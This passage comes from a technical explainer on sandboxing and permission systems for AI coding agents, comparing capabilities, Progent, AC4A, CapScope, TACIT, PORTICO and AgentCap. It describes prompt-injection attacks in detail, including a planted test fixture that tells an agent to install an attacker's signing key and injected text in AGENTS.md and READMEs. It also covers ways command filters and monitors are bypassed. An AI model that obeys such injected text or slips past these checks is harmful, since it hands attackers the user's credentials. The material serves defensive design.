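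Selection would work well for Ana at the start of a task. She could drag `app.py` and `config` into the conversation, and the harness would give the agent handles to only those. It would work badly during a build, which may open thousands of files she doesn't know about. She would have to select whole directories and accept that the agent could access everything in them.

The chooser must also show her what she is selecting. If she picks `config/settings.json`, which links to the shared file, a chooser with all her permissions follows the link and hands over the shared file. This is right if she wanted that file. But if a hostile repository supplied the link and the chooser displays only the link's harmless name, she makes the same mistake as the users in Wiz's GhostApproval tests. The handle refers to the file the chooser opened, which may not be the one she meant.

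### Can anyone take a capability back?

A common objection is that capabilities are permanent. Once a build holds a reference, Ana can't reach into the build and remove it.

Miller and colleagues reply that whoever grants access can arrange beforehand to revoke it. The harness creates an intermediary that forwards requests to the file, gives the build a reference to the intermediary, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Once forwarding is off, neither the build's reference nor any copy it has passed on leads to the file, so the harness doesn't have to find and revoke separate permissions. David Redell described this method in 1974. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, argues that the supposed proofs that capabilities can't support revocation are incomplete because they cover only how references are arranged and ignore what programs like the intermediary do.

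Gutmann (2015) was unconvinced. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, he complained that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully chosen examples and solutions that needn't work in practice. His objection is reasonable for Unix. Forwarding requires every access to pass through the intermediary as a message, whereas a Unix file handle refers directly to the kernel's record of the file. A harness could send the contents through a pipe instead, but many tools need to jump to a chosen position in a file, which a pipe doesn't allow.

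Revoking access is simpler for coding agents, because each command usually runs in a new process. When the process ends, the kernel closes its handles, and the harness can give the next command fewer handles. If Ana revokes access in the middle of a build, she loses the unfinished build, and no method can take back the data it has already read.

### Who can read the keys?

An auditor can see who may read `secrets.env` by checking the file's access-control list. In a capability system, the auditor would have to examine every process that might hold a handle to the file or to a directory above it.

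But the list is less informative than it seems, because the entry `ana` on Ana's machine covers every program she starts. Capabilities instead make it easier to find out what a particular build can reach. Watson and colleagues extended a FreeBSD tool to print each process's handles with their rights. When they examined `tcpdump`, a program that displays network traffic, they found it could still read the user's key presses from the terminal, and they removed that right.

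SELinux keeps its policy in a separate file, which other people can read and analyse but which can disagree with the program. Capsicum puts the policy in the program's own code, so the two can't disagree, but there is no separate document to check. In place of such a document, an agent's harness could record each handle it passes on and the task it was for. The record would be complete only if the programs that receive handles can't pass them to anyone else.

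### Programs that expect global paths

The strongest objection is that existing programs break. A C compiler looks for header files in `/usr/include`, writes temporary files in `/tmp` and starts a linker by its path. All of these fail in capability mode. Even starting a program is difficult, because an executable file normally contains the absolute path of the loader that prepares it to run, so Capsicum needed a modified loader.

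Watson and colleagues adapted several programs and reported what went wrong:

| Program | Size of the change | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| `tcpdump` | 2 lines to enter capability mode, more to limit its handles | It could no longer look up host names, because a library opened its settings file only when first needed |
| `dhclient`, which obtains network settings | 2 lines | It still held broader handles than it needed |
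| `gzip` | 409 lines, about 16% of the program | The compression level didn't reach the sandboxed part, which first looked like a gain in speed |
| Chromium | About 100 lines | The browser already ran risky code in separate processes |

Speed was a minor issue, since the sandboxed `gzip` took only about 2.4 milliseconds longer per run, whatever the size of the file. "Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" names programmability as the largest problem, because a single program becomes several that have to exchange messages. The small number of lines changed in Chromium is a little misleading, since its developers had done most of the work years earlier for other systems.

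A build differs from all of these programs because it keeps discovering new files until it finishes. `tcpdump` and `gzip` open a few files and then process them, so they can give up further access once those files are open.

One answer is to translate paths outside the program, as WASI's library does. Plash, a shell that Watson and colleagues discuss, has the user's permissions but runs each command in a sandbox with access only to the files it needs. Commands in a pipeline can work this way with almost no changes. When run on its own, however, `gzip` also chooses output names and replaces files, and moving that logic into the shell would be awkward.

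A proposal to FreeBSD would have changed the kernel instead. It would have let a parent process supply directory handles as the root and working directory, so that unmodified programs could use ordinary paths beneath them. A FreeBSD reviewer objected that "no global namespaces" was a limiting but clear rule, and that exceptions would make it harder to understand. The reviewer preferred a translation layer outside the kernel. That preference seems right for Capsicum, because other programs rely on the strict rule, but the proposal would have been more useful to someone who just wants to run an untrusted compiler.

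Shill, a scripting language that researchers at Harvard built for FreeBSD in 2014, combines the approaches. A Shill script can't open a path by itself. It receives files and directories as arguments, and a contract at the top specifies what the script may do with each. A script that compiles a student's program might receive a readable source directory and a writable output directory. When the script starts an ordinary compiler, Shill runs it in a kernel-enforced sandbox that allows access only through the capabilities the script passed along. The compiler still uses paths, and the sandbox checks which objects they lead to. Shill bundles the usual program and library directories into a single value called a wallet, so programmers don't have to list them each time.

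The researchers used Shill to grade student programs and to download, compile and install software, so the method can support real builds. But when the script runs the compiler, Shill stops passing references and checks lookups, much as Landlock does. Compared with Landlock, Ana would gain a script whose contract states what each step of the build may use. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) extends this approach to code that agents write, replacing path strings with typed values that stand for a directory and everything below it.

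### Results on the six cases

A handle to `shop` would give the agent the payment keys, because rights on a directory handle apply to everything beneath it and can't exclude one file. In a pure capability system, the harness could pass a substitute directory that leaves out `secrets.env`. But the harness would have to recognise the file by name or inode, and the hard link and the save would cause the same problems as before.

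The results below are therefore based on the same narrow list as for Landlock. The agent's processes run in capability mode with writable handles to `app.py`, `config` and `old`, and read-only handles to the system directories the build needs.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Correct | A lookup beneath `config` can't follow the link to the shared file; Ana can grant that file separately |
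| Hard link | Wrong | The handle to `old` leads to `env.bak` |
| Rename | Correct for `notes.txt` at the top of the project | No handle leads there; if Ana moves the file into `config`, the agent can read it |
| Replacement on save | Correct | No handle leads to the new file or the temporary one |
| Second mount | Correct | Neither absolute path works, and a handle leads to the same files whichever path the harness used to open it |
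| Outside build files | Partly correct | The harness can pass a handle to one cache subdirectory, but the build tool must be able to use it |

The narrow list is inconvenient for ordinary work. The agent can't create a file at the top of the project, and after Ana's editor replaces `app.py`, a running process still holds the old version. If she moved `secrets.env` and its hard link to a directory outside `shop`, the harness could pass the agent one handle to the whole project. The agent could then create and replace files anywhere in it, but couldn't reach the keys unless someone moved, copied or linked them back in.

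## Tool permissions: naming the tool, the command, the argument or the resource

A writable handle to `config` lets Ana's agent change anything in any file there, but she often wants to allow less. Suppose the shop's requests to its payment service keep timing out, and she asks the agent to raise the timeout in `config/client.json` from 5 seconds to 30. The same file holds the payment service's address, which the agent has no reason to change.

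A rule about files can't separate the two settings, because both are in one file. The harness sometimes can, because it receives the agent's request before anything reaches the disk. How finely it can separate them depends on what its rule names.

### One edit at four levels

The agent could make the change with the harness's editing tool or with a shell command:

```
edit_file(path="config/client.json", old='"timeout": 5,', new='"timeout": 30,')

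sed -i 's/"timeout": 5,/"timeout": 30,/' config/client.json
```

| The rule names | Example | It can distinguish | It can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tool | Allow `edit_file` | Editing a file from running a command | `client.json` from any other file |
| The command text | Allow commands that begin with `sed` | `sed` from `rm` | This edit from any other that `sed` can make |
| The parsed arguments | Allow `edit_file` with exactly these three values | The timeout from the address | Nothing about the same change made with another tool |
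| The resource | Allow writing to the timeout setting in `client.json` | The timeout from the address, whichever tool the agent uses | A timeout of 30 seconds from one of 3,000 |

A rule for a whole tool is crude but dependable when a task doesn't need the tool. For example, an agent that only reviews code doesn't need `edit_file`. But allowing the shell allows nearly everything Ana's account can do.

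Ana could also allow only the exact `sed` command. That would be safe enough, but the model might write the command differently next time, and she would get a permission prompt for the same edit.

### Command text and file effects

Blocking `sed` wouldn't protect the timeout, because a Python script or a patch could make the same change. One command can also have different effects at different times. The effect of `make test` depends on the `Makefile`, which the agent may have just edited. `sed` only prints its result unless it is run with the option to edit the file in place.

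Zhong and colleagues counted 4,700 lines of code for the default rules in Codex and 5,600 in VS Code Copilot. More code can parse a command line better, but it can't determine what a project's own scripts will do.

In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 misuse reports, shell access bypassed the rules on file tools. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but failed to catch its effect. A report can fall into both groups, so the two counts can't be added together. Misuse reports also leave out cases where a filter worked. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub that found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

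An allowlist handles unfamiliar commands better, because any command not on it triggers a prompt or a refusal. It doesn't help when a listed command can do several things. Zhong and colleagues describe attackers who used the arguments of permitted commands to write files and run code. A filter is therefore most useful for sparing Ana prompts about harmless commands, with a sandbox to limit the files those commands can reach.

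### Progent: rules about arguments

Most tools other than the shell take named arguments, so a rule can refer to each one separately. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system of such rules that sits between an agent and its tools. In simplified notation, a policy for Ana's request could be:

```
allow read_file  when path == "config/client.json"
allow edit_file  when path == "config/client.json"
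                  and old  == '"timeout": 5,'
                  and new  == '"timeout": 30,'
```

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default, it returns an error message with the reason for the block and an instruction to try something else.

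Rules can also match patterns and compare numbers, and they are easier to write for a narrow tool than for a general one. If the shop had a `set_timeout` tool that took the number of seconds as its argument, Ana could allow any value up to 60. With `edit_file`, the number is inside a piece of text, so the rule has to describe the text.

A language model drafts the policy for Ana from her request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. But the first draft may be too narrow. If the agent opens `client.json` and finds a note that the timeout is now set in `config/network.json`, it needs a new permission to finish the task. An attacker could plant a similar note to obtain a permission that Ana wouldn't want to give.

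Progent handles both notes in the same way. After a tool call, the model may propose a new policy, which Progent compares with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, looks for any call that the new policy P′ would allow and the current policy P would refuse. If it finds none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If it finds one, the update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This is attenuation applied to a list the harness keeps, rather than to a handle.

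The solver can determine that editing `network.json` is a new permission, but not whether Ana would want to grant it. It also doesn't help if the first policy allowed too much.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o, now an old model, both to run the agents and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, the share of prompt injections that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as they did without Progent.

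In these main tests the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates didn't depend on anyone refusing a request. The first policy alone brought the AgentDojo figure down to 2.5%, so most of the benefit seems to come from writing a short list of permitted calls before the agent reads untrusted material. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a careful user probably wouldn't face many prompts.

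It is less certain how well attackers could adapt to these rules. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026, *guardscope*) know of one published test of adaptive attacks. Progent withstood it, but the test used a single attack template.

The results are also weak evidence about coding agents. The arguments of AgentDojo's tools largely determine what those tools do, but the shell takes a whole command as one argument, so a rule about that argument is a command filter.

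### AC4A: permissions for resources

A Progent rule applies to one tool. If Ana's agent can also change the timeout through a settings page in a browser, she needs another rule for the browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches the permission to the resource the agent acts on, so one permission applies however the agent reaches that resource.

Each application arranges its resources in a tree of types. In their calendar example a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action:

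```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

An agent with this permission asks when the user is free in July. The calendar's developers have supplied a function that works out which permissions a call needs, and for this call it returns `Year(2026)::Month(July), read`. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs. The July permission remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what was missing. The agent then tries to add an event on 29 June. The grant covers June, but only for `read`, and this call needs `create`, so AC4A refuses again.

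The same permission works in a browser, where AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent may not use. With the June permission, the agent can see that month's calendar but not the button for saving an event.

For Ana's request, the tree could consist of directories and files, with the settings in `client.json` as a further level. Permission to write to the timeout would then apply to both the editing tool and the settings page. But AC4A can't yet put a condition on a value. Purchases under $200, an example from Sharma and Grossman, would need their own resource type. Progent can express such a limit directly if the amount is an argument.

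Like Landlock, AC4A can't exclude `secrets.env` from a directory it has granted access to, so Ana again has to list the parts of the project that the agent may use.

AC4A's protection depends on the functions and page descriptions that map calls to resources. If a calendar's function returns only January as the resource a call needs, but the call reads events up to mid-February, AC4A allows the call with permission for January alone. On web pages, any element missing from the description stays visible. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the most important practical limit of their system. For the shell, a mapping would have to predict every file a command will touch, which command filters already fail to do.

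A permission also lasts until someone removes it. If a user lets the agent write to one day of a calendar so that it can move a meeting, the agent could later delete another meeting on that day. AC4A has a mode in which a language model grants any missing permissions, and Sharma and Grossman call that mode "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

AC4A's evaluation consists of two demonstrations. One protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game, and the other has an agent book a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the requests it should have blocked, but the researchers triggered those requests deliberately. They ran no benchmark, so there are no figures to compare with Progent's for attacks stopped or ordinary tasks completed.

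### Limiting a Model Context Protocol server

Many of an agent's tools come from Model Context Protocol servers, which are often third-party programs. The protocol's current version, dated 28 July 2026, offers some help with limiting a server by tool, directory or credential.

Limits by tool have become easier to enforce. Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires requests sent over HTTP to include the tool's name in a header. A gateway, a program between the harness and its servers, can therefore allow or refuse a tool without reading the message body. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only the header can distinguish `edit_file` from `read_file` but not `client.json` from `app.py`. Servers that the harness starts on Ana's own machine often communicate through standard input and output, so their messages have no HTTP headers.

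The protocol's Roots feature lets the harness tell a server which directories matter for the current work. Model Context Protocol describes Roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". A server should respect them, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. The July version deprecates the feature, partly because few programs used it, and keeps it working for at least another year. According to Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, nothing replaces it, and developers should give a server its paths directly, as arguments or in its configuration. Ana then depends on the server's own path checks, like the two that failed in the reference filesystem server, unless she also runs the server in a sandbox.

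Model Context Protocol's firmest rules are about credentials. When a server requires authorization, it should specify which scopes, or named permissions, a request needs, so that the harness requests only those. Servers must also check that a token was issued for their own use, which prevents a token for Ana's calendar from working at her bank. The July version adds that the credentials a harness receives from one authorization service are not valid for another. But the server's developers decide how narrow each scope is. If they define a single scope for writing files, it covers `client.json` and everything else the server can write.

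### Complete mediation

All of these rules can restrict only the actions that pass through a check. Complete mediation is the requirement that every action does. A system can meet this requirement even if the check itself is poor.

To measure how far existing controls meet this requirement, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls over HTTP, direct network connections, background processes and jobs handed to a scheduler. They compared eight arrangements, from no control to a check in the kernel.

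For the measurements, the researchers replayed the same 15 actions in every arrangement, without a language model, so every run was identical. Seven actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the decisions each control had logged.

| Place of the check | Actions checked | Actions that took effect unchecked |
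|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP servers | Tool calls over HTTP | All others |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | Tool calls over HTTP | Local tool calls, file writes, new processes, credential reads |
| The same, with local servers also behind the gateway | All seven tool calls | File writes, new processes, credential reads |
| The harness, with or without a gateway | All seven tool calls | All eight others |
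| The kernel, using a control called ActPlane | Seven of the eight others, one of which it stopped | All seven tool calls and one network message |

Adding a gateway gave the harness's own checks more information but didn't extend them to any more actions. The kernel checked almost exactly the actions that the harness missed. Together, the harness and the kernel would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues report no run that combined them.

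The controls differ in the information available to them as well as in what they can reach. A check in the harness can inspect the agent's request to change the timeout. The kernel control can detect that some process opened `client.json` for writing, but not which tool call led to it or which setting will change.

Half of the 15 actions went unchecked, but they are not a sample of what agents do, so the share among an agent's real actions could be different. The actions cover only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. The harness also ran without a sandbox, which might have blocked some of the unchecked actions.

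Toyoda and colleagues count Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files among the operations that bypass checks in the harness. That classification is hard to accept, because Claude Code applies its path rules before those tools run. In that product, the gap is in checking the programs that the shell starts.

### Results on the six cases

Ana's argument rules forbid `edit_file` and `read_file` when the path contains `secrets.env`, and otherwise allow any path that, as the model writes it, is inside the project. Her resource rules allow reading and writing `app.py`, `config` and `old`, and the function that identifies resources resolves symbolic links. The results are inferred from how the two systems work.

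| Case | Rules about arguments | Rules about resources |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Wrong: `config/settings.json` looks like a project file | Correct: the function returns the shared file, which Ana hasn't allowed |
| Hard link | Wrong: `old/env.bak` doesn't contain the forbidden name | Wrong: the permission for `old` includes it |
| Rename | Wrong: `notes.txt` doesn't either | Correct at the top of the project; wrong if Ana moves the file into `config` |
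| Replacement on save | Partly correct: the temporary file is closed only if its name contains `secrets.env` | Correct: no permission covers either file |
| Second mount | Correct for the keys; other files depend on how the rule describes the project | Partly correct: the keys are closed, but so is `app.py` unless the function treats both places as one |
| Outside build files | Partly correct: the build finishes, but no rule limits what it writes | The same |

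Most of the difference between the columns comes from listing what the agent may use instead of forbidding one file, and Progent's rules could also list what is allowed. The symbolic link is the exception, because finding out where the path leads requires checking the file system. AC4A lets the application decide what identifies a resource, so the function could also return inodes. If Ana then allowed files one by one, the agent could no longer use the hard link to reach the forbidden file, but it would lose access to `app.py` each time her editor replaced that file.

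## Capabilities for agents and their sub-agents

A coding agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate conversation with the model, with its own instructions and tool calls, so one might run Ana's tests while another edits her code. Several systems from 2026 are designed to give each agent, or each step of its work, only the permissions it needs. All of them use the word "capabilities" for these permissions, but with different meanings.

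In some systems, the agent writes a program that holds object capabilities as values. Examples are Zhou and colleagues' language-based agent control and TACIT, which Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*.

In other systems, the harness keeps scoped grants, and the model still writes paths and commands as text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes one such system, CapScope, and states that it isn't an object-capability system. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes another, AgentCap, although it also issues a signed token for each approved call.

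PORTICO, described by Santos-Grueiro (2026) in *Lingering Authority*, is somewhere in between. The model chooses from a menu of handles whose meanings are stored in a table it cannot access, much as a Unix program uses file descriptors.

Scoped grants have the same problems as path rules. Programs that hold object capabilities avoid some of these problems, but only while they do all their work through those capabilities.

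### Grants in CapScope

A grant in CapScope is a pair:

c = (e, φ)

Here e is a kind of effect, which can be Read, Write or Exec (running a command). The scope predicate φ takes the arguments of a tool call and returns true or false.

For Read and Write, the test checks whether the canonical path is at or below a given place in the tree. For Exec, it splits a command line into separate commands, each of which must begin with an approved sequence of words or be a simple read-only command such as `grep` or `ls`. A grant for `pytest` therefore allows `pytest tests/` but not a second, unapproved command joined to it with `&&`.

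Three rules determine where grants come from and what they allow:

1. **Mint.** Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the task will need, and ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into grants. Together these grants form a ceiling for the whole task.
2. **Derive.** An agent that starts a sub-agent proposes grants for it. The harness keeps a proposed grant c′ = (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains a grant c = (e, φ) such that φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every argument a. Permission to write in `src` can become permission to write `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse. The harness drops any proposed grant that fails this test.
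3. **Invoke.** A tool call runs only if the agent that made it holds a grant for that kind of effect and the call's arguments pass the test.

Text that the agent reads later can't raise the ceiling. Progent, by contrast, lets the model propose changes to its policy during the task and asks for approval when a change adds permissions. CapScope can also ask the user to approve a missing grant, but its developers switched this off for their tests.

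The file names in the first step could contain an injection, since anyone who contributes to a repository can choose them. Bouras and colleagues do not evaluate that attack.

The harness has a special rule for the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work. It compares the grants the orchestrator proposes for a sub-agent with the task's ceiling, not with the orchestrator's own grants. An orchestrator that holds only Read grants therefore can't edit files itself but can still give a sub-agent permission to write. If it follows an injected instruction, it can still hand out any permission below the ceiling.

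### The runner and the patcher

In the developers' main example, a user asks for a repair to the failing tests of a login module. The orchestrator gives the tests to a sub-agent called the runner and will later give the edit to another called the patcher. The grants look like this:

```
Ceiling for the task              Runner
  Read   project/**                 Read   tests/**
  Write  src/**                     Exec   pytest
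  Exec   pytest, mypy src/
```

An attacker has planted a test fixture, which is code that prepares the tests. When it runs, it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with instructions to put a new one in `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens.

| The runner's request | One policy for the whole task | CapScope |
|---|---|---|
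| Read `tests/test_auth.py` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run `pytest`, which prints the planted message | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write `src/auth/keys.py` | Allowed, because the repair needs to change source files | Blocked, because the runner has no Write grant |

A single policy can't block the last request without also blocking the repair. A list of dangerous file names wouldn't include the file either, because it is ordinary source code. Under CapScope, the runner can still report the message to the orchestrator, which may or may not treat it as true.

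### What the 300 test runs showed

Bouras and colleagues built five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed injected instructions in five places: a README, an agent instruction file (`AGENTS.md`), a skill file (a reusable prompt), a source comment and the test output. The instructions asked for an ordinary-looking action that the repair didn't need, such as running a local utility or writing to a project file. They tested qwen3.5-flash under four sets of permissions, with three trials of each combination, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per set.

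| Permissions | Injected action took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of known dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, which isn't surprising because the researchers chose actions that such lists don't cover. The last two rows make a more useful comparison, because both systems write their rules before the agent reads anything hostile, but only CapScope gives each agent different permissions. In Progent's tests, a short list for the task stopped nearly all attacks by itself. Here it still let 33 through, because the attacker wanted the same kinds of action as the user.

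The model itself wasn't much harder to fool with CapScope. It requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. All three attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, which the orchestrator normally reads before it delegates. Bouras and colleagues explain that attacks can still succeed when a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or when the injected text changes how the orchestrator describes the subtask and therefore which permissions the sub-agent gets.

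Agents using CapScope finished as many repairs as agents under the shared task policy and four fewer than unrestricted agents. Of CapScope's seven failures, two came from a ceiling that omitted a necessary write. In two more, the runner worked out the right edit but the workflow never passed it to the patcher. The other three had passing tests but ran past the time limit.

The extra time is harder to dismiss. Five runs reached the 900-second limit and raised the mean, but the median was still 208 seconds. Much of the delay seems to come from models repeating a refused request, as they did in 27 of the 34 runs with an injected one. A user watching might have stopped them sooner.

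The tests were five tiny repairs with one model, so they provide little evidence about large refactorings or dependency changes, where predictions based on file names would be much harder. CapScope also doesn't keep files confidential. The tests let every agent read the whole repository, and even with narrower Read grants, commands such as `grep` can read files outside them. The harness doesn't check redirections in commands, so an agent without a Write grant could still write a command's output to a source file. CapScope relies on a sandbox to prevent this.

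### Values that generated code can't forge

In language-based agent control, the model writes a short program in Haskell instead of sending a path to a file tool, and a type checker examines the program before any of it runs. Types usually describe data, such as numbers or text, but in Haskell they also describe what a program may do to the outside world. A program of type `Int` can only compute a whole number, while one of type `IO` can read files or use the network.

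ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' implementation, adds a type called `RIO` for programs that may use files only through a few library functions. These functions require a value of type `Path`, and generated code has no way to make one from text. The developer's code starts with one directory, and the agent's program receives a `Path` for it. The operator `//` then narrows that value to something below it. If `project` is the `Path` for Ana's shop, three attempts to read a file would go like this:

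```
readRIO (project // "app.py")                  allowed
readRIO "/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519"            rejected before the program runs
readRIO (project // "config/settings.json")    refused while the program runs
```

The type checker rejects the second line because a piece of text isn't a `Path`. The third line passes the type check, but `//` follows the symbolic link and detects that it leads outside the project. When a program fails the type check, the model receives the error and tries again.

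A program can also call the model again to create a sub-agent. The sub-agent's code must have a type that fits its place in the parent's program. Ana's agent could ask a sub-agent for a function that takes one `Path`, then run that function only on `config`. The function couldn't reach `app.py`, because it would have no `Path` that leads there. But in the published library, any `Path` permits reading and writing, so the agent couldn't pass on read-only access unless a developer added another type.

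A `Path` also isn't quite the same as an open handle. The `//` operator takes a `Path` for location p and a string s, and returns a `Path` for p/s. Zhou and colleagues don't explain whether that value holds an open file or a resolved path. If it holds a path, the check-to-use gap returns, and the type checker can't close it because it analyzes only the program, not the disk.

Zhou and colleagues report no test of these file capabilities, in the main text or the appendices. Their AgentDojo results don't measure how well a `Path` protects a file, because they concern a different part of the system, which labels data by its source and restricts what a program may do after reading it. When the researchers forced sub-agents to follow injected instructions in Slack tasks, the labels stopped all 735 attacks for each of four models. Without the labels, the models resisted between 425 and 621 attacks.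 The labels also reduced the number of completed tasks, from 494–558 to 294–351. The AgentDojo runs suggest that current models can write code that passes the type checker, since they needed only 0.13 retries per run on average.

TACIT uses Scala and takes a similar approach, but its type checker also follows where a capability goes. A program asks for a `FileSystem` value for a directory and can use it only within one block of code:

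```
requestFileSystem("/home/ana/shop") { fs =>
  fs.access("app.py").read()
}
```

If the block returned a function that would read `secrets.env` later, the function's type would record that it still holds `fs`, and the compiler would reject the program. The library also blocks paths outside the chosen directory at run time. But the generated code names that directory as text, so the protection depends on which directories the library lets the code open.

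TACIT can protect data after a program has read it, which none of the file rules described so far can do. When a program reads a file from a location the user has marked as classified, TACIT returns the contents in a wrapper. The program can pass the contents only to a function that holds no capabilities and so can't write a file or send a message. Ana's agent could check that `secrets.env` contains the right number of keys without the keys entering the model's conversation. If the program prints the result, Ana sees it in her terminal, but the model receives asterisks instead.

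Odersky and colleagues tested this wrapper with 131 trials per model, most of which combined an ordinary task with an injection. No secret reached the agent's output in any of them. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. The wrapper made a much larger difference in the 11 trials where the user's own prompt asked for the secrets. Without it, MiniMax revealed them in eight of those trials. The type system is meant to guarantee that no secrets leak, so the trials mainly confirm that the researchers built it correctly and that agents could still work with it.

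TACIT appears to hinder ordinary work very little. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with the usual tools, a difference of five issues. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did slightly better with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues say that an agent could pass some of its capabilities to a sub-agent and let the compiler enforce the limit, but they leave evaluating this to future work.

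### When a permission ends

In TACIT, a permission lasts only until the end of the block of code that uses it. *LACUNA* (2026), a later system that also uses Scala, applies the same limit to code that an agent writes to fill gaps in a program. The agent's permissions are the capabilities available at the gap, and the compiler rejects code that would make any of them usable outside it.

This suits a short program, but a coding subtask may take many steps, with a model call between them. Santos-Grueiro calls a permission that outlasts the subtask it was for "lingering authority". In his example, an agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and finds that `src/serialization.py` must change too. PORTICO handles the second file in four steps:

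1. The agent asks for access. A contract written before the task lists this file as one the agent may request, so the monitor, a program between the model and its tools, agrees.
2. The monitor adds handles for reading and writing the file to the model's menu.
3. The agent edits the file through those handles.
4. The tests pass. The monitor removes the handles and refuses any later attempt to use them.

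Only certain events can end a permission, such as a test run that the monitor started itself or a decision by the user. The monitor ignores the model's own claim that it has finished. The agent can't reopen a closed permission by requesting it again, and the monitor refuses requests for files that the contract doesn't mention. As with other kinds of revocation, the model keeps whatever it has already read.

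To test revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that never removed permissions. In ten runs where the agent tried to read a file again after its permission had ended, PORTICO always refused and the copy always allowed it. In six other cases, the researcher gave a model an injected instruction to reuse an old permission for a file write, a Git change or a network request. The copy carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none. These results show that revocation works as designed, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission, because each attempt was built into the test.

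Revoking permissions can keep agents from finishing their work. In 42 supplementary runs on real Python projects, agents finished every task when permissions stayed open, but only 31 when PORTICO closed them. Some contracts closed a permission too early or gave no way to renew it, and some models didn't ask for it again. In the main coding tests, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs and a fixed allowlist completed 180. A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant anything extra succeeded in only 21% of them, so PORTICO's success depended heavily on letting agents ask for more permissions.

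AgentCap relies on time limits instead. The model requests an action and states a purpose for it, such as paying a bill. If the policy allows that action for that purpose, AgentCap issues a signed token tied to one agent and one session. In its banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one payment. A gateway checks the token's signature, time limit and remaining calls before passing the request to the tool. It also checks which agent presents the token, so a stolen copy is of little use to another agent.

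The declared purpose is weak evidence because a prompt-injected model can supply any purpose the policy accepts. AgentCap's rule about where important arguments originate probably provides more of the protection. For example, AgentCap refuses to issue a token if a payment's recipient appears in a document the agent has read but not in the user's request or another trusted source.

AgentCap reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's 949 attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also reduced the completion rate for ordinary AgentDojo tasks, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand for each set of tools and ran each test once. The checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond. None of the tests involved a coding agent.

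AgentCap's trust score could cause trouble in coding. Each agent starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after every refused or suspicious action. After three in a row, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27 and the agent loses all its permissions. Coding agents often try another route after a refusal, as many did in CapScope's tests, so an honest agent might lock itself out within a minute.

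Signed tokens in general are also hard to revoke, because a tool can check a signature without contacting anyone but can't tell from it whether the token has since been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent needs a new token. Alternatively, every tool can check a published record of revoked tokens, but this requires a connection. AgentCap sends every call through its own gateway, so it can revoke a token at once.

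When an AgentCap agent passes a token to a sub-agent, the new token must keep the same action and resource. The agent can reduce only the token's lifetime, number of calls and number of further handovers. An orchestrator that can write anywhere in `src` therefore can't pass on a token that lets a patcher write only one file there, although the policy could issue the patcher a separate token. CapScope can restrict both where a sub-agent acts and what kind of effect it has, but its grants last for the sub-agent's whole session. A system for coding agents would need to narrow the place, the kind of effect and the duration.

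### Running an ordinary compiler

When Ana's agent runs `make`, the compiler and the other programs it starts open files by path, without any grants, `Path` values or tokens.

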